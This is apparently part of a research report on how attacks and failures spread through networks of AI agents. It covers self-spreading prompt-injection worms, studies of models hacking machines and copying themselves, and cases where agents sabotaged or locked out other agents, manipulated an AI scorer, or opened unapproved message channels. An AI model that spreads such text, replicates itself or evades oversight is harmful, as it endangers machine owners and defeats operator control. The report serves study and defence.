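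More stubbornness isn't always better, because a group of stubborn agents may never agree. More stubbornness would also have made Anthropic's hiring decisions worse, since the lone agent with a different view was often the one that knew the decisive fact. Abedini and colleagues therefore propose that agents adjust how much they trust each neighbour as they go, which lets a group discount an unreliable member while still listening to the others.

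## Can an attack copy itself between agents or between machines?

The errors and preferences described so far spread without anyone intending it. An attacker can also write a text containing instructions for each agent to pass it on, or a program that installs itself on every machine it can enter. People call both of these "AI worms", but they spread under different conditions, and different measures stop them.

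A text worm uses the model that the agent reading it already runs, so it needs no computing power of its own, but it can only affect agents that read what other agents write. The other kind of worm is a program that runs a model and uses it to work out how to reach the next machine. That machine doesn't need to run an agent, but the worm must be able to reach at least one machine powerful enough to run the model.

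The two kinds also differ in who can intervene. Many agents use a model that a company supplies over the internet, and that company can respond to a text worm by closing the accounts involved or training the model to ignore it. A program that runs a freely downloadable model on captured machines has no supplier that could cut it off.

### Texts that agents pass on

Three papers from 2024 showed that an attack can spread between agents. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, and demonstrated it on simple e-mail assistants. In *Agent Smith*, Xiangming Gu and colleagues used an image instead of text and simulated up to a million agents chatting in pairs. One affected agent could start an outbreak that reached nearly all of them, unless agents recovered quickly enough relative to the rate of spread. In *Prompt Infection*, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari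 passed instructions along groups of cooperating agents and found that labelling messages by origin helped when combined with other safeguards.

Earlier experiments used simplified agents, but *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading text on unmodified OpenClaw agents with default settings, in an isolated private network. It counts an agent as infected if the text survives a restart, takes effect and gets passed on to other agents. Earlier examples such as Morris II stopped affecting an assistant once the text dropped out of its working memory.

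The experiment covered five models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful instruction in 2,250 trials, or 50 per combination if they were divided evenly. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. Success varied widely between models, some of which refused to carry out the harmful instruction. Attacks through add-ons called skills succeeded most often, at 82%, and no model resisted them reliably.

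At a success rate of 63%, an infected agent that tried to infect two others would infect 1.26 on average (R = 1.26). This estimate is rough because a trial could involve a longer exchange than one agent reading one message, and the rate can change from hop to hop. The infection travelled up to five hops in the tests but weakened, mainly because the models reworded the text as they passed it on. The tests show that the infection can keep spreading without the attacker, but the chains were too short to show whether it would take over a large population.

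OpenClaw's own sandbox, which is off by default, stopped the attack completely. But none of the publicly available configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the controls that would have broken the cycle. People who publish their settings may not be typical users, but they are probably at least as interested in configuration as everyone else. The attack also worked at a comparable rate on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program with additional security features, so fixing a single fault in OpenClaw would not remove the problem.

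OpenClaw has changed since the March 2026 version used in the tests, and newer models may resist attacks better. The sandbox result should remain valid for longer than the success rates, because the sandbox doesn't rely on the model recognising an attack.

### Programs that install copies of themselves

A self-copying program has to reach another machine, gain control of it, set up a working model there and start a copy that can do the same. Researchers have tested different parts of this sequence, so the success rates they report are not comparable.

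In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself. These include obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the components but posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

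In the same year, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could make a separate, working copy of themselves without human help. Some of these systems used models small enough to run on a personal computer. The result attracted attention because international statements on AI safety commonly treat self-replication as a red line.

The Fudan systems copied files they could already read to a place where they could already write, so they did not have to break into anything. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong of the Fudan group's earlier paper, calls the task "rather trivial". The task took about 30 steps, mostly writing code and using a command line, which language models do well. The critique also objects to the small number of trials. It accepts that the systems could copy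 themselves and adapt when something went wrong, but this falls far short of spreading across other people's machines.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research reported tests in which agents did have to break into other machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent had to find a weakness in another machine, gain access, and leave on it a working model with the software and instructions to continue. The machines had known types of weakness, but nobody told the agent which ones.

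Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) reports that, between models released about a year apart, success rates rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI. The higher figures are for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. Palisade attributes the rise to general improvement in hacking and programming, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* (2026).

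Claude and GPT installed Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, rather than copying themselves, so the 81% is not a rate of self-copying. The copy that Opus 4.6 leaves behind is therefore a much weaker attacker than Opus 4.6. When Qwen models did the whole job, one with 27 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) succeeded in 33% of attempts, and an older one with 122 billion succeeded in 6–19%.

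The first attacker's 81% success rate would apply only to the first jump, so continued spread depends more on how often the copies succeed. If they succeed 33% of the time, each copy would have to attempt four machines on average for R to exceed 1. At 6%, each would have to attempt 17.

In at least one demonstration, the process did continue. The 27-billion-parameter model spread from a machine in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, and each successful jump took about 50 minutes. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes the research as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. That description is fair if replication must include breaking into the new machine, but the Fudan group has an earlier claim to copying alone.

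### A week in a simulated company

Palisade measured single attempts on prepared targets. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a team led from the University of Toronto (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) released a worm into a simulated company network and left it alone for a week. The network had 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness of a kind that occurs in real companies. The worm used a freely available model from 2025 that fits on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

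The researchers repeated the experiment 15 times. These are the averages per run:

| Stage | Machines out of 33 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Administrator access gained | 23.1 | 70% |
| Working copy of the worm installed | 20.4 | 62% |

The copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most. Fewer than half of the attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The worm spread as far as it did because several copies could keep returning to the same difficult machine for days.

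Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops them. Guan and colleagues' worm generated an attack for each machine, and closing one route still left others. It also used published security notices to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. A company that takes weeks to install an update therefore can't assume it is safe because a worm's model was trained before the flaw became public.

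The worm spread slowly, from one machine to about 21, including the first, in seven days, during which nobody removed any copies. Assuming steady exponential growth, the number of copies would have doubled every 38 hours, and each copy would have produced a new one about every 55 hours. At that rate, defenders who removed copies within an average of two days would have kept R slightly below 1. In practice they would probably have had less time, because growth is usually fastest at the start, when most machines are still uninfected.

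Cleaning a machine doesn't protect it if its weakness remains, because surviving copies of the attack can reinfect it, as in the epidemic model without immunity. Fixing the weakness gives the machine something closer to immunity, at least against attacks by that route.

The 62% comes from the main experiment, in which captured machines did not have to run the model themselves. The researchers had only 30 GPUs to run many copies of the network at once, so all the worm's copies used a shared pool of computing power outside the simulated company. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, captured machines had to run the model themselves, and this worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool doesn't inflate the number of machines reached, since copies could fall back on an existing model, but they accept that it may make the spread look faster. A real worm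 might start with only one GPU, and many copies would then have to wait for it.

The worm changed its own code several times after an attack or copying attempt failed. The researchers therefore treated any protection running inside a captured machine as unreliable and enforced the limits from outside. They also checked the machines independently instead of trusting the worm's logs. Companies that rely on security software running on each machine may have the same problem, since an intruder with administrator rights can interfere with that software.

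### Small models on cheap devices

Most household devices can't run a model that needs an expensive GPU, which limits where such a model can spread. This protection may weaken as small models improve. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, suggests that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

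Their evidence comes from separate experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across 15 television boxes, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. Each box cost about $55 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, takes about 43 minutes, and an agent may need many replies to finish a task.

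The closest thing to a test of spreading used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. Of the freely downloadable models tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below a third to nearly 100%. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

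The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two large simplifications in the experiment. First, the imitation devices required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. Second, although each device received a working model, GLM-5.2, which directed the spread, was too large for the devices and ran on a separate server throughout. Disconnecting that server would have stopped the process, whereas the danger Zhou and Freeman warn about comes from having no central point to shut off.

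The prediction of "months" depends on small models continuing to improve at their past rate. If they do, one should match GLM-5.2's score by the end of 2026, which the researchers call a rough estimate. That model would still face slow hardware and devices that require a login. Zhou and Freeman say only that small self-copying systems "may be possible soon after".

They expect such a worm to double in number over days rather than hours. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two. This assumes that the worm never runs out of suitable devices and that nobody interferes. A month is long enough for a company to respond, but the owners of television boxes rarely monitor them, and some manufacturers never issue updates.

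Whether a model can replicate depends on where it has to run, which may explain why Palisade's results appear to conflict with Anthropic's finding about models below 30 billion parameters. A 27-billion-parameter model completed Palisade's whole task a third of the time, but Palisade's agent installed the model on a machine with a high-end GPU, while Anthropic's had to cope with unfamiliar devices and little memory.

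### How much the simplifications matter

Critics raised the same objections to several of these studies. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that in Anthropic's tests the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had orders to spread, and the target machines were open. Nolan quotes him as saying the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, the security tester who found exposed OpenClaw installations, considered Palisade's test settings, with their planted flaws, easier to attack than a monitored company network.

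The studies left out different parts of the problem:

| Test | Did the agent have to break in? | Where did the model directing the spread run? | Did anyone defend the machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | No | On hardware it could already use | No |
| Palisade | Yes, through planted weaknesses | On captured machines after the first jump | No |
| Guan and colleagues, main runs | Yes, through planted weaknesses | In a shared pool outside the network | No |
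| Zhou and Freeman | No | On a separate server | No |

Kurtzer is right that Anthropic's experiment included no hacking, and on a strict definition it included no self-replication either. Palisade's tests included both, so his objection doesn't refute the wider claim. None of the four experiments shows how a worm would fare against people who notice it and respond (last column).

The results are hard to apply to a real network because Guan and colleagues planted a weakness in every machine. Each weakness was realistic, chosen from established lists of common flaws, but putting one in every machine is a harsh test for the defenders. If most machines were up to date, a worm would have fewer machines to infect and might never reach one with a GPU. Only five of the 33 simulated machines were meant to have a GPU, and an ordinary office might have none.

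The size of the models also helps defenders. Developers usually publish weights at two bytes per parameter, so a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 gigabytes. Copying that much data takes over an hour at 100 megabits a second, while a conventional worm can be just a few megabytes. An administrator has a good chance of spotting such a transfer on an office network, but a smaller chance at a research centre where people download models every day. Running the model also keeps a GPU busy, and the GPU's owner may notice the slowdown or the electricity bill.

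Guan and colleagues chose not to hide their worm's activity, so their results can't show how quickly a real company would notice it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers the study stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It adds that familiar measures would still interrupt the spread: dividing the network into separate parts, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating affected machines and installing security updates. An adaptive worm still needs a route to spread, even though it can look for another when one closes.

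Because the agents were told to spread, the tests measured capability and provided little evidence about propensity, which is how often an agent does something it is capable of. An agent that copies itself when told to may never do so otherwise, so the results are weak evidence that an agent will escape on its own initiative. But criminals can give the order themselves, and experts who spoke to Live Science considered that the greater danger.

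### What experts expect it to cost

Laboratory success rates don't translate directly into damage. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti, who work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, tried to estimate the damage from a related threat, in which people use AI to help build worms that destroy or lock data. These worms need not contain an AI model or make decisions.

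Halstead and Righetti use two worms from 2017 as benchmarks, WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage. Both worms relied on attacks leaked from the US National Security Agency, which were unusually powerful and targeted widely used software. Halstead and Righetti argue that the difficulty of developing such attacks is the main thing keeping less skilled people from releasing similar worms, and most of the experts they consulted agreed.

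In a survey conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an attack of this kind within three months. They assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

In the second world, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A separate calculation, based on attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage, put the increase from the first major attack at about $1–10 billion a year.

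Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they had read an earlier version of the report. Their broad agreement with the report on the size of the risk is therefore weaker support than independent estimates would have been. They disagreed considerably about how willing governments would be to release such worms and how capable moderately skilled attackers are. Halstead and Righetti advise treating the figures as orders of magnitude.

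The survey also predates a large improvement in AI. It ran from July 2025 to January 2026, when leading models were good at finding weaknesses but poor at turning them into working attacks. The median expert expected models to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. When they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, so they did not think the scenario had come true.

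Respondents considered two policies. One was to keep models on the developer's own servers, with safeguards against misuse. The other was to give trusted defenders unrestricted access four months before anyone could download the model. The median respondent in each group expected each policy to reduce the risk compared with immediate, unrestricted release, but opinions differed widely on how much.

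Several respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, because more capable ones could get around them. Others doubted that defenders could make good use of a four-month head start. Finding a flaw may take an AI model hours, but an organisation still has to test the repair and install it on all its machines. Some also argued that releasing the weights later would cancel much of the benefit.

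Both policies concern models that developers have not yet released. The worms in the Palisade and Toronto experiments ran on models whose weights people have already downloaded, and developers cannot recall those copies.

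## Does the danger come from the agents' capability or from the system that connects them?

Guan and colleagues' worm took over about 20 machines in a week, partly because its model could work out a separate attack for each one and partly because every machine on the network had a weakness. The worm might have failed with a less able model or on a better-protected network, so we can't tell from this result alone which of the two to focus on.

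On the capability view, the agents' abilities determine what can run out of control. On the dynamics view, feedback and tight connections produce runaway behaviour even when the parts are simple. On the combined view, the effects of capability and dynamics multiply. More capable agents succeed in a larger share of their contacts and open new channels, while the network's structure determines whether the process crosses the threshold above which it grows.

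### The case for capability

Experiments that keep the task the same and change only the model best support the capability view. In Palisade's break-in tests, for example, newer models succeeded far more often than older ones, and better connections can't explain the difference. Halstead and Righetti's work on destructive worms also fits this view, because it treats the difficulty of developing an attack as the main barrier.

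Capable agents can also change the network. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a package server as a message board, so a diagram of the approved connections would not have shown the most important channel.

If capability were the whole story, though, systems with almost none should be fairly safe.

### The case for dynamics

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and he attributed such accidents to two properties of a system.

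One property is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a safety-engineering paper, describes as the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions between components. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) explains that no single operator in such a system can immediately foresee what an action will lead to. The other is tight coupling, in which one step follows another with little time to intervene. For example, an automatic e-mail reply is tightly coupled to the message that triggers it, while the reply to a letter that waits in a tray until morning is loosely coupled.

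"Normal" here means that the accidents follow from how the system is built, though they may still be rare. Perrow also warned that extra safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

The theory is hard to apply before an accident because complexity and coupling have no agreed units for judging whether a system has too much of either. *Beyond Normal Accidents* considers the theory too limited and proposes a different systems approach. A system's complexity and coupling can also change. Air traffic control became less complex and less tightly coupled as its organisation and equipment improved.

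Hammond, Chan and colleagues apply similar thinking to AI agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report. They expect networks to grow larger as agents take over from people, because software is easy to copy. They also expect faster interactions and denser connections, because agents respond quickly and can deal with many kinds of system. In Perrow's terms, speed tightens the coupling, and size and density add complexity.

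One of their experiments shows how a fault can be hard to notice in a single step. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested whether the model could still answer factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the rate of loss was constant, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the answers that were still correct. An editor checking one rewrite might well have accepted it. A newer model would presumably lose less per step, but any steady loss adds up if the chain is long enough.

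Hammond and colleagues go further and argue that agents can each serve their owners faithfully, with very similar goals, and together produce a disaster. They still treat capability as relevant, since their list of risk factors includes the abilities and habits that competition between agents may encourage. The stronger, strict dynamics view is that simple parts are enough to cause a disaster. Three older failures are a test of this view because none involved a system that could reason.

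### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet. It reached thousands of the roughly 60,000 machines then connected. He meant it to spread widely without drawing attention, but many machines slowed to a halt or crashed.

The fault lay in the worm's rule for copying itself. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on Morris's criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally left it alone if it did. Morris feared that administrators would set their machines to give a false "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway after every seventh "yes". He underestimated how often the worm would check each machine.

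If each copy makes m checks on infected machines during its life, it adds m/7 surplus copies on average. This is the loop gain, and the copies multiply once m exceeds seven. Morris expected routine shutdowns, every week or two, to clear the copies before they accumulated. But *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) records that one machine in Chicago logged more than 225 attempted infections in seven and a half hours. On an infected machine, that many checks would have left about 32 surplus copies.

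Spafford describes the rule slightly differently but also thinks it was the main cause of the overload. On one machine at the University of Utah, the number of programs waiting for a turn rose to 100, while fewer than 10 was normal for such a machine outside working hours.

Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm, but overloaded machines and networks delayed it for well over 24 hours. Some sites had also disconnected themselves for protection, which slowed the spread of advice and repairs. The cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

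### Slammer

In January 2003 a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, infected at least 75,000 machines. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that the worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It carried no instructions to damage anything, but the traffic it generated caused flight cancellations and cash-machine failures.

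Slammer was only 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. The code that chose addresses at random had bugs, so a single copy would never have tried large parts of the internet. The bugs hardly mattered because there were many copies, starting from different points.

An earlier worm, Code Red, used the same basic strategy in 2001 and doubled every 37 minutes. Code Red had to wait for a response from each machine it tried, whereas Slammer sent itself in one short message and moved on. One infected machine would become 65,536 after sixteen doublings, which would take a little over two minutes at Slammer's initial rate and almost ten hours at Code Red's. Slammer took longer in practice because it clogged the networks it was using. Despite spreading more slowly, Code Red infected more machines than Slammer, over 359,000.

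Many network operators were filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour. This eased the load on the networks but protected almost no machines, since nearly all the vulnerable ones were already infected.

Guan and colleagues' worm, directed by a language model, doubled about every 38 hours. Slammer initially spread some 16,000 times as fast because it was simpler, but it could enter only machines with one particular flaw, for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. The newer worm was capable of finding different flaws on different machines, so it could attack more kinds of target.

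### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its own software made unwanted trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, though nobody had attacked it. The SEC, the US markets regulator, traced the loss in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

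The program contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test the old function again. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so on the eighth server that setting started the old function without its counter.

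That server kept sending orders because its program wasn't notified that they were complete, although another part of Knight's system had recorded this. From 212 customer orders, it produced more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order and nearly 1,500 a second.

Staff then spread the failure by trying to repair it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and the old function started up on those too. Before that, the failure was a process without a stopping condition, like the background programs that the agent Ash left running in *Agents of Chaos*.

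### What simple systems can and cannot prove

The three cases rule out the strict capability view, because a mistaken copying ratio or a missing counter can be enough to cause a runaway process, even in a simple system. They also suggest that using less capable agents would not make a badly connected system safe.

These cases don't establish that capability hardly matters. Morris and the unknown writers of Slammer were skilled people who built their knowledge of software flaws into the worms. An agent that can find flaws itself no longer needs such an author. Knight's failure is harder to attribute to capability, because no one designed it. The program did a great deal of damage only because it had authority to trade with Knight's money and no automatic limit on how much.

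These three cases are also famous because they got out of control. Many other bugs and worms died out on the same networks, so we can't use these three to estimate how often simple parts produce a disaster.

### Multiplying three factors

The combined view is easiest to state for anything that spreads from agent to agent. Earlier, R was the number of contacts times the chance of passing something on. That chance has two parts, how often an agent tries and how often it succeeds when it does:

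R = contacts × propensity × success rate.

Suppose an affected agent has 20 contacts, tries to pass something on to 10% of them, and succeeds in 40% of its attempts. R, the average number of agents it affects in turn, is then 0.8, and the spread dies out. If a new model doubles the success rate to 80%, R becomes 1.6. If the new model also finds a channel to ten more agents, R becomes 2.4. But if training has cut the share of contacts it tries from 10% to 2.5%, R is only 0.4 with the original contacts and 0.6 with the extra ones. A more capable model can therefore make the same network more or less dangerous.

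When danger is a product of factors like this, we can't attribute a specific share of it to capability, just as we can't attribute a share of a field's area to its width. We can still ask which factor would be easiest to reduce.

Propensity, or how a model tends to behave, should be considered separately from capability because equally capable models can behave very differently. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which groups of agents played a repeated game where cooperation paid off for the group. Successful strategies passed to the next generation of agents. Claude groups cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often stayed below 60%, although the models had started with similar capabilities. All of these models are long out of date, so their ranking means little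 now, but the size of the differences is still informative.

Instructions can change propensity too, as OpenAI's preliminary test with the harness and standing instructions of its coding product suggested.

The agents' capability and the system that connects them aren't fully separate factors, because two models can do things together that neither does alone. In a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, individual models produced vulnerable code on request in less than 3% of attempts, while a capable model with safeguards and a weaker one without them together did so in 43%. Testing either model alone would not have revealed this ability.

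The formula also doesn't apply to failures in which agents pass nothing on, because these have no reproduction number. Examples are Knight's trades and a crash in which many trading agents sell at once after reading the same headline. In such failures, the number of agents, their shared habits and the system's spare capacity matter more than success per contact.

### The agent cases compared

The agent cases differ in what a weaker agent would have changed:

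| Case | What was passed on | Channel | What limited it | Would a weaker agent have prevented it? | Would a different connection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents told to answer each other | Replies | Group chat | The agents stopped after about an hour | No, automatic e-mail replies can do the same | Yes, a limit on replies |
| Three agents migrating one program | Sabotage and retaliation | Shared server | Lockouts, truces or agents giving up | No, older models settled less often | Yes, a separate copy for each agent |
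| Agents flooding a job queue | Congestion | Shared queue | The queue's capacity | No, a short script can do the same | Yes, a fixed share for each agent |
| Outdated notice in a team | A false claim | Team messages | Very little in five of six frameworks | Unlikely | Partly, a central supervisor can block some workers' mistakes |
| Simulated share crash | Falling prices | The market | Agents ran out of shares and other traders bought | No, simple stop-loss orders caused some of the worst falls | Partly, staggered trading raised the number of agents needed |
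| OpenAI agents' message board, July 2026 | Requests, answers and shortcuts | Package server | Most agents never joined | Perhaps, if it gave up sooner | Probably, if agents couldn't write to the server |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | News of a way in | The message board | Many agents stopped at once, and Hugging Face shut out the rest | Yes, if none could break in | It would probably have been much smaller |
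| Text worm among OpenClaw agents | A planted text | Messages and add-ons | Models reworded the text or refused | Unclear, it might resist less but also copy less accurately | Yes, OpenClaw's sandbox stopped it |
| Worm in a simulated company | A program directed by a model | Company network | Failed attacks | Largely, since it had to adapt to each machine | Largely, if the network had separate parts |

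The last two columns are mostly judgements, because few researchers have rerun a case with a weaker agent or a different connection. The migration conflict and the sandbox are exceptions.

Weaker agents would clearly have done less harm in the attack on Hugging Face and in the simulated company, where agents had to break into something. They would have made little difference in the everyday loops and pile-ups. Capability seems to matter most when an obstacle, such as a locked machine, stands in the way, and least when the agents already have permission to do the damage. An agent with unlimited execution authority meets fewer obstacles, so for its owner the danger comes more from the system that connects the agents than from their capability.

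A different connection would have helped in every row, but this is weaker support for the dynamics view than it seems. Cutting a connection nearly always works because nothing can spread between agents that have no connection at all, but it also stops any useful work that depended on it. Similarly, an agent too weak to do anything can't do harm. A fair comparison would measure how much useful work each remedy prevents, and for most of these cases nobody has done that.

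### Do stronger models coordinate better?

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't emerge naturally from greater intelligence, or from making each agent well-behaved on its own. However, in its migration experiment, Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, reached a truce in 98% of episodes. If more capable agents were reliably better at working together, some of the danger would shrink as models improved.

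The two findings are compatible, since some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had locked the others out.

Another Anthropic experiment shows more clearly how models and group size interact. Groups of 10 to 80 agents, using five Claude models, had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. Each agent proposed changes to a shared codebase, and Anthropic counted how many were accepted. As the groups grew, the accepted share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes, and few were accepted. Newer models got most of their changes accepted. Larger groups therefore hurt some models far more than others, which is roughly what the combined view predicts.

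Not all the newer models had learned to collaborate. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, but this changed only the agents' instructions, not their access to the code. The games were bad in every case, so combining changes smoothly doesn't guarantee a good result.

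Where agents don't depend on one another, their capability seems to matter more than the system that connects them. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, a group of Mythos Preview agents found 266, while a group of Opus 4.8 agents working in the same way found 41. Independent Mythos Preview agents found 21, but they used about a quarter as many tokens and were told to search only the core of each program. Within those core areas, the two approaches found similar numbers of flaws for the same number of tokens, so sharing between agents added less than a comparison of the totals would suggest.

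Anthropic attributes the failures to the models' propensities. Every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own motives and that agreement isn't proof, but the models didn't act on this unprompted. If Anthropic is right, training could change the behaviour without making a model more capable. One guess, in a LessWrong post about the study, is that this has already happened and that Mythos 5 coordinates well because Anthropic deliberately trained it to. The published results can't settle the question because newer models differ from older ones in both ability and training. Comparing two versions of one model, one trained to cooperate and one not, would separate the two effects.

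Better models might also reduce the need for teams, as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues. An owner who can give a whole job to one agent has fewer connections to worry about, but that agent will still interact with other people's agents in markets, inboxes and shared code.

### What each view implies for testing

If the danger comes from the agents' capability, the natural test is to measure what a single model can do, as RepliBench does for self-replication. Such a test is fairly cheap to run, and its result can inform a decision about releasing the model in any setting. A model that can't install a copy of itself even with help won't be able to do so alone in any network, although it might in combination with another model.

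On the dynamics view, a safe result from one agent is weak evidence that a thousand will be safe together. An agent that keeps asking a queue for a slot may seem harmless until all the others do the same. Tests therefore have to run a whole population and vary the number of agents, their connections and their speed. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, for example, flash crashes were rare but became usual when the number of agents doubled.

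A test with one agent can miss propensities too. In another experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained a small, now outdated model on documents describing how language models can be manipulated, then had it write film reviews for a high score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another language model, but never when told that it was a person. A safety test with only human users would therefore have missed the behavior.

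In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no security testing of leading models that went beyond individual systems. Anthropic's experiments show that this has begun to change, but they use only Claude models. A realistic test would include agents from competing companies, which may not want to share unreleased models or test results. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange such tests.

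They also suggest using small models as stand-ins, because a large population of the best models would cost too much. The combined view is a reason to be cautious about this substitution. In the song experiment, less capable models herded more, so a population of small models could exaggerate the danger of herding. It could also understate another danger if the small models never found an unapproved channel that a stronger agent would have used.

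Testers who take the combined view would have to vary the model and the network together. They could start with pairs of agents and measure how often one tries to pass something on and how often it succeeds. The product of these two rates and the number of contacts would give a first estimate of R and show which networks are near the threshold. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on a single handoff, so those networks would still need full population runs, at several sizes and with the strongest model their owners intend to use.

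## How much do narrower permissions and isolation contain?

If a network of agents is found to be near the threshold, its owner can lower R before anything goes wrong by limiting what each agent may do and can reach. Most of these limits are older than language models, but they are harder to set for agents because an agent chooses its own steps and its owner rarely knows in advance which permissions a job will need.

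Each measure acts on a different quantity and has its own cost:

| Measure | What it mainly lowers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Harm per affected agent, and contacts if the removed permission led to other agents | Some legitimate actions fail, and someone has to write the rules |
| Short-lived credentials tied to one task | Harm per affected agent, and the time it has to do it | Work stops when a job outlasts or outgrows its credential |
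| Separate credentials for each agent | Harm per affected agent, and often contacts | More credentials to manage, and extra steps for jobs that span several systems |
| Sandboxes and virtual machines | Harm to the host computer, and contacts through its files | Setting up, and some loss of speed |
| Network access denied by default | Contacts | The agent can't fetch a page or a program until someone permits the address |
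| Approval for irreversible actions | Harm per affected agent, and the chance of passing on if sending needs approval | The owner's time and attention |
| Limits on creating sub-agents | Loop gain | Large jobs take longer |

### Permissions that fit the task

Suppose an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the monthly rent payment to match. It needs a tool that edits scheduled payments, but the same tool could redirect a different payment to a stranger. A rule that checks only the tool's name would allow both, so least privilege has to cover the details of an action, such as which payment the agent may change and to what amount.

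*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) measured how much unneeded authority permission systems leave open. Using 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used test of resistance to prompt injection, it tested whether five systems would allow thousands of actions that the tasks didn't require. Irreversible actions and actions affecting other people counted for more. On this weighted measure, the five systems let through 8–30% of the unneeded actions, compared with 36% for rules based only on tool names. Rules derived from the tasks' solutions let through 0.2% and still allowed 91% of the required actions, but in practice owners don't have the solutions.

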